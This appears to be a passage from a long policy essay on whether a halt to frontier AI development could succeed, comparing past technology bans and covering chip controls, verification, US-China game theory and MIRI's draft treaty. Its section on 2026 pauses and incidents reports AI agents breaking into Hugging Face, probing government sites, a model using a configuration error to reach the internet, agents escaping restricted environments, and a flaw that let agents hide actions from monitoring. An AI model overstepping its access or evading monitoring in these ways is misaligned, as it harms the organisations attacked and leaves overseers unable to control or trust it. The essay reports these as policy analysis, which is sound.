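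Laws are also slow to change. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon realised that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not revise the rule until 1996. Nobody can predict where research will lead, either. In the 1960s few people would have guessed that the study of certain bacterial enzymes would make gene splicing possible. A ban on a field that seems unpromising or alarming may therefore prevent discoveries nobody expected.

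These are good arguments for narrow rules that expire unless renewed, and for alternatives such as professional codes or limits on publishing dangerous details. They are weaker against restrictions on a product or material, because a legislator can define a CFC much more easily than a dangerous line of thought.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a broader objection with his technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses the conjecture alongside a survey of bans and writes that "none of the bans have been watertight." He counts the bans on margarine, recreational drugs and file sharing among the less successful, and the treaties on blinding lasers and the military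 use of weather modification among the more successful. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide and enforce the rule. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in private and had strong reasons to do so.

The conjecture has no deadline, so a delay of any length is consistent with it. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and engineers at a London museum finished one of his machines more than 150 years later, in 1991. The conjecture is therefore a serious objection to a permanent prohibition but almost no objection to a ten-year moratorium. No past case could refute it, since a believer can always answer that somebody will build the technology later. Sandberg sees the danger as a reason to work deliberately to prevent the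 conjecture from coming true, and to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones.

### Why nobody can simply count successes

Anyone who wants a success rate for restrictions has to decide which attempts to count, and several biases affect the answer.

People forget successful restrictions more easily than failed ones, because an abandoned project may leave only a plan in an archive, while a technology that escaped restriction is all around us. Maas thinks this makes us too pessimistic about restraint, and he is probably right about military projects, many of which were secret.

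Counting infeasible technologies as examples of restraint makes restrictions look more effective than they are. A 1977 treaty forbidding the military use of weather modification has held, but the cloud seeding that the United States tried in Vietnam was unreliable, and nobody has developed a useful weather weapon since. Maas warns against the reverse mistake of assuming that whatever people abandoned could never have worked. Distinguishing restraint from infeasibility requires archival research into what officials believed when they made the decision, and for most of these cases nobody has compared the documents.

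Researchers can also choose a definition of success after they know the result. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. It was a success for three decades by Scharre and Lamberth's definition, but a failure if success requires permanence. Sandberg's remark that no ban is watertight and Grace's that restraint is common could both be true of the same list of cases.

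Some well-known examples may not have happened as people describe them. Sandberg found little evidence that the Ottoman Empire had a comprehensive ban on printing, though writers often cite a long Ottoman ban as a restriction that worked.

A better study would record restrictions and their goals when governments or scientists first propose them, then follow them all. Vaynman and Volpe come closest because they started from technologies rather than successful treaties. But their method covers only weapons, and they judged each case in hindsight.

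### The cases compared

In the table, a plus means the feature made restriction easier, a minus means it made restriction harder, and ± means the effect was mixed. Every score is a judgement, and a question mark shows where the evidence is especially thin. Knowing how a case turned out could bias its scores, particularly the score for how much people gave up.

A *chokepoint* is an input that is scarce, easy to trace and hard to replace. A *clear line* leaves little doubt about what is forbidden. *Verification* means that others can detect a breach. *Small sacrifice* means that people gave up little profit or military advantage. A *substitute* counts only if it avoids the original objection. *Visible harm* means that people had seen serious harm to humans, animals or the environment before the restriction began. *Early stage* means that no industry or army yet depended on the technology.

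| Case | Choke-point | Clear line | Verifi-cation | Small sacrifice | Substitute | Visible harm | Few capable actors | Early stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US funding limit on stem cell lines | ± | + | + | ± | ± | −? | − | + | Grant holders obeyed; other funders stepped in |
| Gene-splicing pause | + | + | ± | + | − | − | + | + | Held for seven months |
| 14-day embryo limit | + | + | + | + | ± | − | ± | + | Held; pressure to extend it |
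| Cloned babies | ± | + | ± | + | + | + | ± | + | No confirmed breach |
| Gene-edited babies | − | + | − | ±? | + | ± | − | + | One known experiment |
| Biological weapons | − | ± | − | ±? | + | + | ± | − | Mostly held; large Soviet breach |
| Assemblers | −? | ± | −? | ±? | +? | − | ±? | + | Nobody tried a ban |
| Mirror bacteria | ±? | ± | ±? | + | + | − | + | + | Too early to tell |
| Gun design files | − | ± | − | + | − | ± | − | − | Copies stayed online |
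| Gun kits | + | ± | + | ± | − | + | + | − | Probably some success |
| Gun-blocking printers | ± | − | ±? | ± | − | ± | − | − | Not yet in force |
| Encryption exports | − | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | Slowed ordinary users, then collapsed |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | + | + | + | − | ± | + | + | − | Mostly held; ten countries acquired them |
| Chemical weapons in war | ± | + | + | ± | + | + | − | − | Mostly held, with breaches |
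| Blinding lasers | − | + | ±? | + | + | − | ± | + | Held |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | Failed in wartime |
| Nuclear power | + | + | + | ± | + | + | + | − | Held in some countries |
| Geoengineering | ± | ± | + | ±? | ± | − | ± | + | Held so far; weakening |
| Human challenge trials | + | + | + | ± | + | + | ± | ± | Rare, but legal |
| CFCs | + | + | + | ± | + | + | + | − | Held, with small breaches |

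With eight features and only twenty cases, some combination of features could explain almost any result, but no single feature looks essential. Blinding lasers had no chokepoint, and governments restricted CFCs long after an industry had grown up around them. The three most demanding cases required people to give up something they badly wanted. The encryption controls collapsed, and navies abandoned the limits on submarines even though submarines are large and few countries could build them. Only the nuclear weapons restrictions mostly held, and they combined scarce materials with a clear line and inspectors who could check it.

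## Which of these features AI has

AI has an equivalent of the scarce materials that made nuclear weapons easier to restrict, because developers train frontier models on advanced chips that very few companies can make. But there is no agreed line between safe and dangerous systems, and the methods for inspecting AI training have mostly not been put into practice. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also has millions of paying customers.

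### Chips and data centres

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, cites this concentration as one way AI is easier to regulate than other technologies. A government that wanted to limit the supply of these chips would need to deal with only a few companies.

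The United States has used this chokepoint since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions have left Chinese developers with fewer good chips than their American rivals, but they have kept releasing strong models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported in November 2026 that alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips had come under scrutiny. A chip fits in a suitcase, so some will always get through. But training a frontier model requires gathering, connecting and powering many thousands of chips, which is hard to do in secret.

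AI data centres are easy to find. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. But an inspector who finds one can't tell from a photograph whether its owner is breaking a rule on training, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one.

### Falling compute needs and published models

Chips are a good chokepoint only while developers need a lot of them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. They want governments to build a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping any training run above a set size. They concede that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit obsolete.

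Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take fewer than 500 in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly lower the compute limit as new models matched the performance of older ones with less compute. As the limit fell, it would apply to more companies, and eventually to universities and hobbyists.

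Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long halt, because money and talented people would move to other industries. Developers also test new algorithms by running experiments, so they would learn less with fewer chips. This is plausible but untested. People trying to get around the limit would have the strongest reasons to keep looking for better algorithms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a different conclusion from the same trend. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, they accept that a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years if research continues. They therefore want governments to restrict research as well as chips, while frontier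 AI still needs huge numbers of chips. This would prevent laptops from becoming sufficient, but it would require governments to regulate ideas, which are much harder to inspect than data centres.

A halt on training would also stop new open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers need the same chips. But the models already published would stay in circulation, like the gun files, and the best of them are close to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

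### Few developers and a worried public

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so an agreement among them is at least conceivable. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026, which would have been very unlikely with four hundred companies.

The public is uneasy too. Half of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. The poll published with the superintelligence statement that year found similar unease. People can express concern in a poll without giving anything up, so these numbers don't show how many would accept higher prices or slower growth to get a halt.

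In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, considers political will the main bottleneck. He thinks people often judge what is possible by today's politics. Opinion could change quickly as AI affects more people's lives.

The incidents of 2026 have given people more concrete reasons to worry about AI. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

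Several of the restrictions that held, including those on chemical weapons and CFCs, followed visible harm. The AI incidents so far have been break-ins, which alarmed the companies involved but were far less serious than poison gas or a hole in the ozone layer.

### What a halt would take away

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing. Investors who pay that much expect profits from models that do not exist yet. A halt would badly hurt a small number of very rich companies, so they would have strong reason to fight it. Opponents of the limits on human challenge trials never had so much to lose.

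Militaries also want AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Scharre and Lamberth found that states keep weapons they consider decisive, however horrible they are. Nobody knows whether AI will be decisive in war, but a government that believes it will be is unlikely to give it up under a treaty it can't verify.

AI's uses in ordinary business may be less of an obstacle to halting it than they seem. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a ban on developing more capable AI could let people keep using today's chatbots. Most customers would notice only that the products had stopped improving. The two also favour exceptions for medical AI, as long as it stays narrow and well supervised.

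These exceptions would be AI's closest equivalent to the substitutes for CFCs. Carlsmith discusses a similar proposal by Anthony Aguirre to develop more limited tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Such tools might provide many of the same benefits, but Carlsmith guesses that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

### No agreed line

Developers can count the operations in a training run, so compute is the easiest basis for a rule. A common threshold is 10^25 operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention limits on the speed of a group of connected chips, such as 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Neither number marks a point at which AI becomes dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute partly because the alternative, testing models for dangerous abilities, can't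 reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

The companies prefer limits based on what models can do. Amodei wants a qualified government agency to set the capability thresholds he proposes, but he suggests no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose using "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, together with other tests. They call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the proposal lacks a first limit, someone to check compliance and a consequence for breaking the rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories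 and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

A compute limit is as clear as the 14-day limit on embryo research, but it has to keep changing. A capability limit could stay the same for longer, but experts would argue about whether a particular model had crossed it.

### Checking compliance through the chips

People have studied verification in more technical detail than any other part of a halt. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each kind has no known major failure. Weaker systems did worse. International inspectors once concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly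 developed a bomb despite their visits, and governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers.

This record is encouraging, but it wouldn't include undetected violations. Baker also counts only a few known attempts at serious violations of the strongest systems, so those systems have rarely been tested.

For AI, Baker considers only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. He relies on a technical proposal that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. In outline, it would work like this:

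1. Chip makers and owners register every advanced chip, so that inspectors know how many exist and where they are.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that the owner can't alter.
3. The developer keeps records of each training run and uses them to prove that the declared run would have produced those snapshots.
4. Inspectors visit data centres to confirm that the registered chips are present and that nobody has tampered with them. They also look for unregistered chips elsewhere.

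A developer who secretly trained a forbidden model would then have to explain snapshots that didn't match any declared training run, or hide enough chips to train it elsewhere.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would enforce a limit as well as record what happened. One type would stop after a set number of operations. Another would require its owner to renew a digital licence, and a third would connect only to a fixed group of other chips, so nobody could combine thousands of them for a large training run. Governments would support these controls with a worldwide register of chips and identity checks on buyers.

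Much of this is unproven. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their mechanisms are ready to use, particularly those that require changes to the chips. Nobody has shown that a chip could keep accurate records for years inside a building controlled by a hostile government with skilled engineers. Companies have also installed millions of chips without these features, and if a halt began soon, its enforcers would have to inspect those chips by ordinary means or remove them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, makes verification harder still, because much of the computation consists of running the model, as a company does for its customers.

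The other obstacle is that inspections could expose secrets. AI is widely used, and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements on technologies with both features nearly always fail. Baker proposes developing inspection methods that confirm how a company used its chips without revealing its data or software. If these methods worked, inspecting an AI data centre could become more like inspecting a uranium plant. They still need a lot of research, and Baker treats them as a condition for success.

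Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than governments already accept for nuclear sites. But he wrote in 2023 that governments would probably tolerate less expense for AI, because they gave its dangers a lower priority. He recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors visited only research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and Americans and Soviets inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

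### Would research move abroad?

In 2023, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett both wrote that a lasting ban on AI would need far more than inspections. Heninger quotes Belrose's fear that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett expected an indefinite pause to fail eventually without "a worldwide police state", because researchers could move to countries with weaker rules and better algorithms might let someone build a dangerous system on a home computer. He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He agreed that a police state would be less bad than an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence showed that one was.

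Heninger replied that heavily regulated research has seldom moved to more permissive countries. American regulation made nuclear power stations too expensive to build, but no other country took over as the source of new reactor designs. An experimental reactor in north-western China is based on one that Americans ran in the 1960s. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective, and Heninger says this is because the best medical research is still in the West. He argues that research seldom moves because centres of innovation are hard to build, since they need money, educated people, the rule of law and a good chance of future profit. Copying an existing invention is much easier, so he thinks it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading.

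This is a good answer to the fear that AI companies would move to a small country with no rules. The companies would also have to move their data centres, and American law can reach Americans who work abroad. The answer is much weaker when a rival country already has its own centre of innovation. Embryonic stem cell research carried on in countries with flexible policies, many of which already had good laboratories. China has some of the world's strongest AI companies, so the work could continue there without anyone moving.

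Heninger and Barnett disagree mainly about how a halt could be enforced beyond about fifty years. Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might produce a fifty-year pause. Heninger's examples come from restrictions that lasted about that long, and he says there is far less evidence about a thousand-year halt. He doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because either would collapse if the next generation stopped believing in it.

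Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban need not intrude on ordinary people any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. They also argue that governments already hold back many technologies, often too much. American regulators delay medicines, local rules limit housing, and every state requires hair stylists to pass a licensing exam. These examples show that governments are willing to impose rules with serious downsides for society, but not that they can stop a technology altogether, since a licensing exam only restricts who may cut hair.

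### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If China is the main obstacle, a lot depends on whether each government would prefer to hold back when the other does. People often describe the race between them as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other. Betrayal earns a prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other one does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet.

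Carlsmith thinks the race may be more like a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should wait for the stag if he expects his partner to wait, and chase a hare if he expects his partner to leave, so either outcome is stable once both hunters expect it.

He illustrates the point with made-up numbers for the risk of human extinction, which the table shows from one country's point of view. The figure for both countries rushing uses an assumption added to his example, that each has an even chance of finishing first.

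| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10% risk; neither country dominates | 60% risk; rival leads the world if people survive |
| **You rush** | 50% risk; you lead the world if people survive | About 55% risk; either country may lead |

If the rival rushes, rushing is the better choice for you too, because you think you would be a little safer and you would prefer to lead. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Whether leading the world is worth that added risk depends on how much you value a future in which neither country dominates. We can call that value *s*, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a future that you lead is worth 1.

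- Holding back is worth 0.9 × *s*.
- Rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Holding back is therefore better if *s* is more than about 0.56. Suppose a shared future is worth halfway between one you lead and one your rival leads. Holding back is then better if you value a world led by your rival at more than about a ninth of one you lead. If you think a world led by your rival would be as bad as extinction, the same risks produce a prisoner's dilemma.

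The result also depends on the assumption that going slowly reduces the risk to 10%. If it reduced the risk only from 50% to 45%, you would hold back only if a shared future were worth more than about 91% of one that you led. The argument that this is a stag hunt therefore depends on whether safety research can make real use of the extra time.

Carlsmith warns that real governments may fit neither game. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would rush whatever the other side did, and would not want a mutual slowdown. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" sounds more like that leader than like a hunter worried about his partner. But Carlsmith argues that assuming the worst can bring it about. If each side announces that the other will certainly cheat, both have a reason to rush, even if both would have preferred to wait.

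How useful verification would be also depends on which game applies. Showing each side that the other has stopped may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still want to cheat, so an agreement would also need penalties.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends a strategy that suits a stag hunt. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei would not take the first step because he opposes any pause.

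### Pauses and agreements in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found.

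OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost". Reuters reported that month, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions show that a leading company can stop frontier training within days and will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons. But OpenAI was responding to problems with its own systems, and it decided for itself when it had fixed them.

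Anthropic's restraint was more deliberate. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no incident forced the company to act when it announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. UA.News reported that smaller experiments continue during the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

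Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is reasonable, and it suggests that securities law may currently be one of the better checks on what AI companies say about their pauses.

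Even if honestly observed, waiting periods may achieve little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposed rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up AI research. Waiting 60 days after each new model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That reason does not depend on the speculative forecast behind the exact figures.

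OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Outside evaluators could help. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

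On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. Amodei welcomed it as support for the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to stop training. It may help outsiders learn what companies are doing, and enforcing a later restriction would require that information.

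The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting that month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

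A hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure as they broke into Hugging Face, the US government would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. A hotline restricts nothing by itself, but it can come before agreements that do. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963 and first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. Nine years is a long time in AI, where GPT-4 went from the most capable model in the world to obsolete in less than three.

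## How complete and how long a halt would have to be

Only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, so by one standard the effort to limit them has gone well. By another it failed several times, because India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The right standard depends on how the harm grows. The harm from guns is roughly proportional to their number, so a law that keeps half of all untraceable guns away from criminals prevents about half the harm.

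AI Impacts points out that with most past technologies, the harm grew roughly in line with how much the technology was used. Someone who worries about nuclear waste, for example, probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, and in that case a restriction as effective as those on nuclear power "still will not be adequate".

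Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar argument in a late 2025 debate, which Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* transcribes. He argued that people introduced seat belts and speed limits after cars had crashed, but nobody proposes to learn about hydrogen bombs that way, because even one mistake would be too many. He thinks superintelligence is more dangerous still. His opponent, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies remain free to release a superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. People whose estimates differ this much will disagree about how many breaches of a halt would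 be acceptable.

A halt that some developers break could still be worth having even if Tegmark is right. A breach is fatal only if the violator builds a dangerous system before others intervene or researchers learn to make such a system safe. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. He expects the first few years of restraint to be the most valuable for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

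### How much time a leaky halt gains

A simple calculation gives a feel for this. The numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose a halt covers a share *s* of the world's frontier AI work and cuts the covered work by a fraction *c*, but a fraction *d* of the lost work moves somewhere the halt doesn't reach. The remaining pace of progress, as a fraction of the old pace, is

*r* = 1 − *s* × *c* × (1 − *d*)

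If the halt covers 70% of the work and cuts it by 80%, and a quarter of what it cuts moves elsewhere, then progress continues at *r* = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.58 of its normal rate. Five years of progress would take 5 ÷ 0.58, or about 8.6 years. Even with so much work continuing or moving elsewhere, the halt would gain more than three and a half years, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thought well worth having. If three quarters of the lost work moved instead, the gain would shrink to about ten months.

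The formula adds up everyone's work but doesn't account for who is ahead, which matters a great deal if the leaders stop and their rivals don't. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

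The formula also holds *r* constant, although better algorithms would let the remaining developers do more with the chips they have. Carlsmith calculates how quickly a project that ignored the halt could catch up with a leader that had stopped. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a halt, as Heninger expects, but AI systems that do AI research could speed up their improvement.

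### The chance that nobody breaks it

A different calculation applies if even one breach would be too many. Suppose *n* actors are able to break the halt, and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody has broken it after *T* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*n* × *T*)

For illustration, if five capable actors each have a 2% chance per year of breaching a halt, the chance that it lasts ten years is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With two such actors, the chance is about 67%. With five, the chance that it lasts fifty years is less than 1%. For a halt among five actors to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, each actor's yearly risk of a breach would have to fall to about 0.2%.

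Real breaches would not be independent. If one government left, others might follow, and several could exploit the same flaw in the inspection system. When breaches cluster, having none is more likely than the formula gives, but a halt that fails is more likely to collapse completely. The number of capable actors would also grow as the compute needed fell, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

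The formula's most important omission is what happens after a breach, because it treats every breach as the end of the halt. A government that starts a secret training run has not yet built a superintelligence, and its rivals may find out before it does. How long they have depends on the hardware. Scher and colleagues think a country that still had its chips might move quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole chip industry might need a decade or more. They would still let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

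### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. They wrote their draft treaty for a world in which a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a global moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's version specifies limits:

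- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Governments must also prohibit research that advances general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

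The upper limit is strict. By MIRI's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much computation to train R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres, even in countries that had never signed. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and others could still attack it if it resumed the work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. It is also unclear who would enforce these terms against the United States or China, since bombing either could start a nuclear war, so the draft works only as long as both governments support it.

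The research ban may be the weakest part of a halt. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, admitted that verifying it looks pretty hard. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But a few people with ordinary computers could look for a different approach to AI, and governments might never find them through interviews.

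MIRI wants a halt soon. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, when you know you are getting closer but can't see how close. Stopping early would also require much less intrusive enforcement. Until someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors only need to limit training, but after that they must also control who runs the model.

Waiting has advantages too. The philosopher Toby Ord expects gradual progress to make the danger visible and an agreement easier to reach, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a much less complete case for a treaty, and for enacting it now, than for the danger itself. The fog argument supplies part of the missing case. It is strong if a dangerous system could arrive without warning,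 but much weaker if warning signs come first.

How long the halt must last depends on what people would do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use it to make some humans intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, and would prefer to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be capable and trustworthy enough for the job. They propose a halt that could last decades, but concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

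Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophe for a few years. He is much less hopeful about preventing one for decades, because secret work on algorithms is hard to detect. Plans that need a longer halt are therefore less likely to get enough time.

### How a halt would end

The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 said in advance which meeting would end the pause. An AI halt would need a similar plan for ending, and it matters whether work resumes by default. Wiblin reports that Ord prefers what he calls a moratorium to a pause, because a moratorium lasts until society decides to end it, while work resumes automatically after a pause.

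MIRI's draft agreement has no expiry date, and lifting its restrictions would require the United States and China to agree. Governments would review it every three years. The possible conditions for ending it include a record of alignment research solving problems over several years, a consensus that the field's methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Because the two countries are rivals and each would have a veto, they might fail to agree even after all of these conditions had been met.

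In his debate with Ball, Tegmark proposed an agency for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Before releasing a system, a company would have to convince independent experts, with a quantitative case, that it was safe. Riskier systems would have to meet higher standards. Translation software would pass easily, but Tegmark thinks nobody could yet make such a case for superintelligence, and he would be content to wait twenty years.

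This approach avoids having to define superintelligence in law. Tegmark illustrated it with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that make babies' limbs fail to develop would miss a drug that damaged their kidneys, so it is better to require general evidence of safety. He wrongly said thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, where the FDA had refused to approve it, so the true history supports his proposal better than his version does.

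Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for evidence about particular parts, such as whether a turbine blade meets a technical standard, not for proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent evidence would be for a general AI system. He also argued that researchers can find out whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one and testing it in a restricted setting. If the law forbids that, researchers can't gather the evidence needed to lift the ban, and if it lets one approved group do it, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

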